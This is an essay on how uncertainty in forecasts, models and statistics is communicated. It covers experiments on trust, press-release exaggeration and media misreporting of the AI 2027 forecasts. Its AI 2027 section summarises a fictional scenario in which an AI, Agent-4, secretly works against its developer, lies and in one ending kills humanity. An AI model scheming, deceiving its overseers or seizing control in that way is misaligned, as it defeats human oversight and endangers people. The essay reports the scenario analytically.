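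*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews that found people fairly consistent in their own use of words like "likely" but substantially different from one another. A minister who always uses "likely" to mean 80% therefore has little reason to suspect that her adviser means 55%. Nationality seems to matter less among English speakers. In a large online quiz described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski found that American estimates were only slightly higher than British ones. The gap can be wider between languages. *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

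Professionals can struggle with numbers too. In a test described by the Institute of Medicine, 24 doctors had to combine several probabilities to interpret a screening test for bowel cancer. Only one got the right answer from percentages, but 16 did when the same information was given as counts, such as 30 people in 10,000. Counts might also help people work out the overall chance of an outcome from a set of scenarios, since that requires combining probabilities too, although the doctors' test did not involve scenarios.

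Professionals therefore also disagree about what the words mean. The evidence that printing a numerical range beside the word helps comes mainly from the public, but the benefit appeared across 17 languages, and there is no obvious reason to expect ministers to differ.

### Negotiators at the Paris summit

For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The researchers wanted to know how much policymakers change their minds when they see the results of climate models.

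The policymakers first gave their own probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, assuming that countries kept the pledges they had made before the conference. The median probability they gave for staying below 2°C was 8%. The conference later adopted a goal of "well below 2°C". Only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers rescaled the rest.

The researchers then described a scenario in which global emissions stayed roughly constant from 2030 to the end of the century, and showed what 30 climate models projected for it. Each policymaker saw one of three charts. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the models' results, with a line at the mean. One chart showed nothing else, another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. The policymakers gave their four probabilities again, this time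 assuming the scenario's emissions.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% did not move at all. Bosetti and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of probabilities by squaring the four differences, adding them up and taking the square root. On this measure, the average gap between the policymakers and the models fell from 0.41 to 0.32, about a fifth. The policymakers' second answers were still closer to their own first answers than to the models' figures.

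The chart with a dot for every model worked best. People who saw it were more likely to move their answers closer to the models' results in every range except warming above 4°C, the range that matters most for planning against severe outcomes. Participants rated the full set of dots only marginally more informative than the plain box and found all three charts equally credible, so asking which chart they trusted would not have revealed which one changed their answers.

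Bosetti and colleagues are too strict in considering it rational for anyone without special knowledge to adopt the models' figures, because the spread of 30 models is not a probability distribution and models can share the same error. The COVID-19 hub's combined 95% intervals contained only about 80% of outcomes, so a policymaker who treated the climate models' range as too narrow had a reasonable case, though ignoring the models altogether is harder to defend.

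Participants may also have answered a different question. The researchers asked for the chance of each level of warming if emissions stayed constant, but a negotiator who doubted that they would might have allowed for that doubt and given her own forecast instead. The study cannot distinguish this from stubbornness or loyalty to a national position. Asking each participant how likely the emissions pathway was would have helped to record that doubt separately.

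The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 100 European business students who were preparing for a mock climate negotiation. The students started from similar beliefs but moved further towards the models' figures, and 25% adopted them almost exactly. The type of chart made no significant difference to them. Students may read charts differently from officials, or the group may have been too small to show the effect. Testing only the students would have given the researchers no reason to recommend the dots.

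### What COVID-19 policymakers asked for

For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people from 12 countries and Hong Kong about the charts they had used during the pandemic. Nine were policymakers, three were independent scientific advisers and 15 were modellers. The interviews lasted about an hour and took place between April 2023 and May 2024.

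Nearly everyone asked for simple charts, usually a line showing the past on the left and projections on the right. Interviewees in several countries liked to see options, such as one curve for each possible speed of transmission. They wanted the same format every week and the same vertical scale on every chart, so that one scenario did not look worse than another only because of its axis. Some found it useful to have a horizontal line marking the number of intensive care beds. Policymakers also had to explain the charts to other officials, so the charts had to be clear even when presented by people who had not made them.

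Modelling teams disagreed most about how to show uncertainty. Many stopped showing a central line because officials fixed on its exact values, and the American hub's website hid it by default for a similar reason. Modellers in New Zealand settled on showing 10 to 15 individual simulated epidemics, and Australian modellers also showed a sample of them. In South Korea, however, when modellers showed officials several estimates during the Delta wave, the officials asked whether cases were going up or down. The modellers switched to a single best estimate for Omicron. Decision makers in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide intervals confusing and asked for estimates they could act on.

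Some of these preferences conflict with what the decision requires. One interviewee considered confidence intervals important to academics but not to policy. Yet the health manager in the earlier example should clear beds until the chance of needing another falls to 5%, and cannot find that point from a single best estimate. Interviewees in Britain and Uganda said that policymakers grasped doubling times more easily than R, but Vallance had written that Johnson struggled with doubling times as well.

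Hadley and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of what officials will tolerate in a briefing, but much weaker evidence of what they will understand. The researchers did not test whether anyone read a chart correctly, and they recommend surveys that would. Only 12 of the 27 interviewees were users of models rather than modellers, and in three countries the researchers interviewed only modellers. Interviewees were also recalling events from up to four years earlier.

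### Bands, lines and extreme curves

The Paris experiment supports showing individual results, but it used dots for a single year. Projections over time raise further problems, some caused by how modellers draw the charts.

A shaded 90% band usually contains 90% of the simulated epidemics in any given week, but not always the same ones. If the weeks were independent, only 35% of simulations would stay inside the band for ten weeks (0.9 to the power of 10). Weeks in a real epidemic are closely linked, so the share is higher, but still below 90% unless the same simulations are outside every week. The upper edge of the band also joins high values from different simulations, so it may show a long plateau that appears in none of them.

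Individual lines avoid this problem and show that epidemics can peak at different times. But a dozen lines can easily leave out the bad outcomes. If modellers pick 12 simulations at random, there is a 54% chance that none comes from the worst 5% (0.95 to the power of 12). The New Zealand team chose its lines from within a band, which excludes the extremes. The resulting chart suits officials who want a sense of the variation, but not those who have to plan for a severe case.

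Some advisers who explained charts to ministers told them to look at the best and worst cases instead of the peak of one curve. Those two curves are quick to explain, but they don't show how likely either case is, or whether most simulations lie near the top or the bottom of the range. On the British chart of October 2020, the highest curve got most of the attention.

Australian forecasters drew a line on their chart at the number of intensive care beds occupied in an earlier wave, and printed beside it the probability that occupancy would exceed that number. A similar probability would have helped a hospital planner compare the two COVID-19 policies that McCabe and colleagues simulated. The policies' median curves looked nearly the same, but the chances of running out of beds were 50% and 70%.

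## What stated uncertainty does to trust and to news stories

Many scientists fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubt, and psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments. Regardless of whether they are right, an editor may also cut the range or the condition before anyone reads it. A group at Cardiff University has studied this problem by tracing how health claims change between the research paper and the newspaper, and by running a randomised trial. Hardly any of the research on either problem used scenarios with several branches.

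### Ranges and verbal hedges

The most thorough tests of trust used ordinary statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed, while others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or were told that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

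The sentence reduced trust more than the range did. The next table shows the pooled effects from all four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the estimate. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Range beside the estimate | Sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
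| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range gave readers more information than the sentence did, so this was not a clean comparison of numbers with words. Readers who saw the range learned that the unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5%, while those who saw the sentence learned only that it might be wrong by some unknown amount, which is a sensible reason to trust it less. A sentence such as "the true figure is probably within 5% of this" might have preserved trust as well as the range did.

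In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". This did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. With nothing to compare the range to, readers apparently noticed that it was there but not how wide it was. That is a problem for anyone publishing scenarios, where the top of a range may be ten times the bottom.

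Small changes of format also affected trust in the third experiment, which used a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure did not measurably reduce trust in it, but adding "±99,000" or giving the range without the central figure did. The difference between the ± format and the worded range may not be reliable, because the ± format did not measurably reduce trust in the fourth experiment, on migration. Calling the number "estimated" did not reduce trust either, but only because readers did not take the word as a sign of uncertainty.

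In the test on the BBC site on 15 October 2019, readers of an article about the labour market randomly saw one of three versions, in which unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not hold for a hostile audience. The range also showed careful readers that the reported rise might not have happened, because it included 3.8%.

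In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) report much the same for COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. The first effect is hard to count as a drawback because, as van der Bles and colleagues also point out, a reader who trusts an uncertain number a little less has understood it.

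### Sea-level predictions with a best and a worst case

Scenario modellers make claims about the future, unlike statisticians measuring unemployment. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested such claims on a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. Some read only that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet in 100 years. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, either alone or with a best case of 1 foot.

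According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), stating the full range of a prediction rather than a single estimate raised the share of people reporting high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Stating the worst case alone did not raise trust. British officials who published a reasonable worst case without a lower figure were therefore using the less persuasive and less informative version.

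Half of the participants then read a second statement that storm surges could make the effects of sea-level rise worse "in unpredictable ways". This eliminated the gain in trust from giving a range. Stanford reports that high trust fell to 4.9 points below the level among people who saw only the single estimate, but the paper's abstract reports only that the gain was eliminated.

The abstract's wording is safer. If the participants were split evenly among the six combinations of messages, each group had about 196 people, and a difference between two groups would have a standard error of four or five points. A drop of 4.9 points could easily be due to chance. Even the 7.9-point gain is less than two standard errors by this rough calculation, so it needs replication.

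The storm-surge statement also combined an admission that scientists could not predict everything with a warning about an additional danger. Some readers may have reacted to the danger, or to the feeling that the scientists were piling on bad news. The experiment suggests that adding a vague warning to a clear range can undo some of the good the range does, but it does not show that modellers should leave out effects they can't quantify.

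### Confident worst cases and reversals

Kreps and Kriner (2020) studied a more politically charged subject, COVID-19 models, in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. In May and June 2020 they ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Reading a disparaging quote about the models from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, reduced support for using them to guide reopening by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, probably because people expected it and discounted it.

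Other experiments varied the message about the models. Some versions acknowledged their uncertainty, some used it to attack them, and some presented the most alarming projections as if they were close to certain. The alarming version raised support for using models by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. (Cornell University's press release gives both percentages without making clear whether they are percentage points.)

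The increase may not last. Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* explains that the third experiment covered large reversals that followed new findings. Kreps and Kriner conclude that reversals can weaken the benefit of a confident message or even reduce trust in science. But they did not follow the same people for months while a real projection failed, so the long-term harm is partly an inference.

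Another experiment, in early April 2020, tested a real reversal in the opposite direction, from reassurance to warning. Researchers showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths and reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. Those reminded were less likely to change their own estimates in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. Early reassurance can evidently damage credibility too, which is a reason to be wary of advice that warns only against alarmism.

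Coverage of Kreps and Kriner's work shows how easily a condition can be lost. The university headlined its release *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), but the only effect the release reported for sensational messages was the 21% increase in support. The headline omits that the erosion depends on the projections later proving wrong. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, wrote that Kreps wanted scientists to "sidestep uncertainty altogether", though Kreps had recommended nearly the reverse. In the article's next sentence, Kreps says scientists should acknowledge that models are simplifications.

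### Why the results seem to conflict

Kreps and Kriner report that emphasising uncertainty can erode trust in some contexts, while van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range reduced trust very little, and Howe and colleagues found that it increased trust. Much of this disagreement comes from what each team compared. Van der Bles and Howe compared an estimate with a range to the same estimate without one. Kreps and Kriner compared measured messages to frightening ones, and mainly measured support for using models in policy. A frightening message can win more support than one that is honest about uncertainty, even if stating the uncertainty does no harm compared with giving the number alone.

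Recent reviews suggest that the average effect of stating uncertainty on trust is close to zero. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found mixed effects across 48 experiments.

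The effect of stated uncertainty on credibility depends somewhat on the kind of uncertainty. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge increased credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas reporting disagreement among experts had an effect of −0.12. Both effects are tiny, but the second is awkward for ensembles because readers may take divergence between models as a sign that the experts don't know what they are doing.

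An average effect of zero can also hide gains in trust among some people and losses among others. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25 to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain part of the split. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that stated uncertainty lowers trust more when the evidence supports what people already think. Someone convinced that the sea will rise 4 feet loses a little trust on hearing that it might rise 1 foot, while a sceptic may be pleasantly surprised by the admission.

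Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern in their migration experiment, where people for and against immigration reacted to uncertainty in the same way. But the researchers measured participants' attitudes to immigration, not their beliefs about how many migrants there were. A person can dislike immigration and still find the official figure about right, so the two findings are compatible.

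### Exaggeration in press releases

Scientists tend to blame journalists for lost caveats. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked this in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the paper: advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about humans based on animal research.

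| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the press releases, though journalists added some. If every release had led to the same number of stories, about 70% of the stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims, and over 80% of those with exaggerated claims about humans, would have followed a release that already exaggerated. Scientists usually approve these releases before they go out. There was little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

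Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis on releases from 2014 and 2015. They found the same link for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice, which the newer releases exaggerated less often.

This evidence is all correlational. A finding that coffee prevents dementia might tempt the press officer and the journalist to overstate it independently, in which case a more careful release would not change the news story. The evidence on caveats has the same problem. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found that caveats were much more common in news stories when the release included them, and that such releases got no less coverage. But the journalists who covered those releases may have been more careful to begin with and added caveats anyway.

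### A randomised trial of careful wording

To test whether the wording itself made the difference, the Cardiff team persuaded nine press offices at journals, universities and funders to let them alter releases before publication. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, in which the team randomly assigned 312 health-related releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may be linked to" instead of "causes" when a study had found only a correlation. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both changes and the fourth got neither.

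Press officers could reject the suggestions, and some releases in the control group were already cautious, so the team analysed the results in two ways. The first analysis compares the groups as assigned, which preserves the randomisation but dilutes any effect. The second compares releases by their actual wording. The differences are larger, but this comparison is correlational again because press officers chose which suggestions to accept.

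| Outcome | As assigned | By actual wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence, with and without matching wording in the release | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| News stories with a caveat, with and without one in the release | 15% and 10% | 20% and 0% |
| Releases that got coverage, with and without matching wording | 55% and 55% | 58% and 60% |
| Releases that got coverage, with and without a caveat | 53% and 56% | 66% and 52% |

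In the randomised comparison, careful press release headlines made news headlines slightly more accurate and did not noticeably reduce coverage. The increase in caveats from 10 to 15% could be chance. The second column shows a much larger difference, 60% against 32%, but that comparison doesn't benefit from randomisation, so quoting it alone would be misleading.

Many control releases had also adopted the cautious style, so the small difference between the groups as assigned is weak evidence that wording has little effect. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study came out. Publicity from that study may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

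Even when a release contained an explicit caveat, only about one in five stories did. A condition such as "if nobody acts" is therefore probably safer inside the main claim than in a later sentence, which an editor can cut without touching the number. CDC put the condition in the main claim of its Ebola summary, and some early reports kept it. But nobody has run the same trial on scenario projections, and an editor may be more willing to drop a condition from "1.4 million cases" than to change "may be linked to" into "causes".

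### Misleading headlines on accurate articles

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether a misleading headline does harm when the article beneath it is accurate. The misleading headlines were true, but each emphasised a secondary point in the article instead of the main one. For example, one article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade, and the headline mentioned either the rise or the long decline.

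All participants read the full article, but the headline still affected what they took from it. It mainly affected memory of the details for factual articles, while for opinion pieces it affected inferences. After a headline about the dangers of genetically modified food, for example, people predicted more harm to public health than the article justified. The researchers suggest that a headline steers how readers interpret the article, and that readers then struggle to correct their first impression.

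Much the same thing happens when a newspaper leads with the unmitigated scenario. The article may explain the condition further down, as Scientific American did with the Ebola projection, but this evidence suggests that the explanation helps less than the journalist might hope. The experiment used short articles about familiar subjects, though, and did not test numbers that hold only under a condition.

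### Trust and good decisions

These experiments differ considerably from a scenario report. The sea-level study, for instance, gave participants a single range of 1 to 7 feet and did not tell them how much of it depended on future emissions. Benjamin and Budescu (2018) came closer in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, which showed people sets of sea-level projections from several experts. The projections in each set were precise but conflicting, vague but in agreement, or both vague and conflicting. But those experts disagreed about one future, and a reader who takes the difference between two policy branches for that kind of disagreement has misunderstood it.

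Trust is also a poor measure of whether people make good decisions. Kreps and Kriner's most alarming message produced the most support for using models, but a minister who believed it would have been misinformed. A hospital manager who fully trusts a single figure may clear the wrong number of beds and do worse than a colleague who only partly trusts a well-labelled range. In most of the trust experiments, participants said how trustworthy a number or source seemed but had no decision to make.

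A more relevant experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could show one group two projections, say 500,000 deaths without measures and 20,000 with them, and show another group only the higher figure. They would then tell both groups that the government had acted and that modellers now expected 20,000 deaths, and ask whether the modellers had changed their minds. If people who had seen both figures were much less likely to say yes, publishing the two together would be more useful than adding any caveat.

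## AI 2027 and the reports that its authors had changed their minds

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that a leading expert, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had put back the date at which artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. The date came from AI 2027, a scenario that he and four co-authors had published nine months earlier. His forecast had changed, unlike Neil Ferguson's figure for an epidemic without a lockdown. But journalists made the change look larger than it was by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from a new model.

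*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people at every task by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he founded. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their material in a livelier style. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and got comments from more than 100 people.

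### The story and its two endings

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 it sells AI assistants that often bungle their tasks. By early 2026 its own models have made its research on algorithms 50% faster, and in February 2027 China steals one of them. The next month OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top coders working at 30 times human speed. Because other parts of research become bottlenecks, progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

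Each model then helps build its successor. By autumn the most capable one, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

From this point, AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and by mid-2030 AI systems have killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a weaker model whose reasoning they can read. Its successors become superintelligent in April 2028 and remain under human control, though only a small committee holds that control.

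### How the endings differ from model runs

The two endings of *AI 2027* resemble the unmitigated and mitigated branches of an epidemic model, but the AI Futures Project wrote both by hand. It wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step without aiming for a particular outcome. It then went back to the committee's decision and wrote the most likely path it could find to a future in which humans stay in control. Ferguson's team, by contrast, ran one program with and without restrictions, so the difference in deaths was the model's estimate of what the restrictions would achieve.

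The AI Futures Project chose the happier ending in advance, so a reader can't conclude from the story that a vote to slow down would save humanity. Several other things also have to go well after the vote, including the technical research and a presidential election. The project credits this ending partly to "luck, rude awakenings, pivots" and says that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

The race ending includes some mitigation. OpenBrain has a safety team and government oversight throughout, and its chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring for Agent-4. Ferguson's team considered the absence of any response to COVID-19 unlikely, but the AI 2027 authors did not consider the race ending unlikely. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy", which makes the race ending closer to a forecast than to a projection. They also said that neither ending was a recommendation.

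Some readers with similar fears thought the slowdown ending much too hopeful. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, praised the scenario but called the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and said the slowdown contained "wildly optimistic miracles". Neither this reviewer nor the scenario's authors would have supported a minister who assumed that the two endings were equally likely.

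The group's later stories have the same limitation when used to compare policies. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, and has the company deal with Agent-4 differently than in the slowdown ending. Because two assumptions changed at once and people wrote the consequences, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the new outcome.

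### Where the dates came from

AI 2027 used models to estimate its dates, relying heavily on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a given reliability. Length here means the time a skilled human would need for the task. This "time horizon" had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. One model extrapolated the trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. A second estimated how long it would take to close the gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering work.

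The two models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, and the story used the earlier one. Lifland's own median was 2030, though, because he allowed for mistakes and missing factors in both models. The philosopher who criticised Report 9 wanted Ferguson's team to make this kind of adjustment.

### The mode, the median and the median parameters

After the January reports, the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which distinguishes three statistics. The mode is the year a milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. The third is the date a model produces when every input is set to its median value.

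The mode and the median differ when a distribution is lopsided. A waiting time can't be shorter than zero but may be very long, so forecasters often describe it with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the bell curve has a variance of s², the mode equals the median multiplied by e^(−s²), and the mean equals the median multiplied by e^(s²/2). Take an invented forecast with a median of five years and s² = 0.69:

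| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Mode | 2.5 years |
| Median | 5 years |
| Mean | 7.1 years |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 27% |
| Chance of arrival after more than 10 years | 20% |

A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully call the third year the most likely one, although the chance of arrival in that year is only 13%. She could also tell one newspaper "two and a half years" and another "five years" without having changed her mind.

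In an exchange with a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its forecasts spread uncertainty over many later years, partly because it projects that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly further into the future.

The output at median parameters can be different again. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a model run on median inputs gives a total of four. But the nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the median of those is 10. The gap is usually smaller than this, but a single run on median inputs doesn't necessarily give the median forecast.

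### The January 2026 reports

The Guardian ran its story just after the group released a new model. The Irish Examiner also published the story, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the article, Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", with the date for autonomous coding moving from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence now expected in 2034.

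The AI Futures Project objected to this comparison and to similar ones in the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. The year 2027 was the old mode, while the new dates were the new model's output at median parameters. Those parameters were Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's, and Lifland had always expected later dates. So the articles would have shown a delay even if neither man had changed his forecast. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter. The group also complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that it was once confident about 2027.

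The authors admitted that the mistake was easy to make, because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Journalists were writing about Kokotajlo, but the website showed results for Lifland's parameters by default, as disclosed in a note in the corner of the page. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

The Guardian's article contained most of what a reader needed to spot the problem. It said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo's remark that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". But the headline and opening had already told readers that he was backing down, and the experiments on misleading headlines suggest that a later correction does not fully undo that impression. The phrase "most likely" probably added to the confusion, since many readers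 will take it to mean "probable", and the most likely year can still be quite improbable.

Other outlets introduced further errors as they picked up the story. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 a "central estimate", a term that fits a median but not this mode. TechCentral.ie moved the possible extinction of humanity several years later, from the Guardian's "mid-2030" to "the mid-2030s". The subtitle of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "doomsayer" rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End", although the Guardian had said that the new forecast contained no date for that.

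### What had actually moved

A fair comparison uses the same statistic, person and milestone. The table gives each author's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a date is given only as a year, the change is measured from the middle of that year.

| | Publication, April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
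|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years later |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also puts Lifland's earlier median at about 2031. Both men had therefore changed their forecasts substantially, and a headline saying that they now expected AGI later would have been accurate. Kokotajlo had been open about this, giving a median of the end of 2029 in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November.

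Part of the gap between the title and Kokotajlo's new median predated publication. His median had been 2027 since late 2022, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. The 2027 date was for autonomous coding and the 2034 date was for superintelligence, so readers who compared them might have mistakenly thought that the forecast had slipped by seven years.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

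Three months after the press reported a delay, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*.

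An automated coder is an earlier milestone than AGI, so comparing Kokotajlo's January median for AGI, December 2030, with his April median for an automated coder would repeat January's mistake in the opposite direction. The shift would appear to be two and a half years, when the like-for-like change was about one and a half.

At least some much smaller outlets reported the April move correctly. AI Productivity, a specialist news site, led with the eighteen-month figure. *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, by Smith, was labelled "AI-Generated". Neither report is evidence that the newspapers from January ignored the change, but most people who had read about the delay probably do not follow such sites.

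The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and appears to be the latest as of early October. It adds a simple method that anyone can check. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, a gain of 1 over the unaided speed of 1. He expects this gain to double every five months and puts an automated coder at a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around spring 2028.

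That date depends heavily on the first input. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value today, and starting from that value, the process would take about 44 months, until spring 2030. The group's full model also uses METR's time horizons and the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo is slightly more confident because all three approaches gave similar dates. But the forecasters supplied the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

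The August update also adds a missing condition. The forecasts are now for when a milestone will arrive if progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down, for example. Earlier supplements had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the AI Futures Project concedes that some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Some of the earlier medians therefore depended on an unstated condition, which readers of the January articles could not have known. The omission matters more now that the group campaigns for a slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If governments agreed, nobody could judge the forecasts by whether the milestones arrived on the predicted dates.

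### Whether the title invited the misreading

Alexander announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about an 80% chance that progress would be slower.

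The same year can be both the most likely one and an unusually fast case. In the lognormal example, 80% of the probability also lies after the mode. But very few readers will work this out from a title, and Kokotajlo's longer median was in a footnote on the scenario's own website.

Kokotajlo has said that the team considered moving the story back by a year. They decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a lot of time without changing the scenario's implications. He had also explained the difference between the mode and the median to the technology journalist Kevin Roose, and did not expect people to treat the difference as so important. In November 2025 the group added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were later.

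The criticism of the title is largely fair. A year in a title looks like a prediction, and by publication 2027 was earlier than every author's median forecast. The authors reasonably wanted dates that people could check later, but they could have kept those in the text and left the year out of the title without rewriting the whole story.

### What a detailed story does to probability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the scenario a "work of fiction". A more precise version of his complaint is that each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Suppose a plot has ten turning points, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The whole plot then has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10), yet each step will seem reasonable to someone reading them in order.

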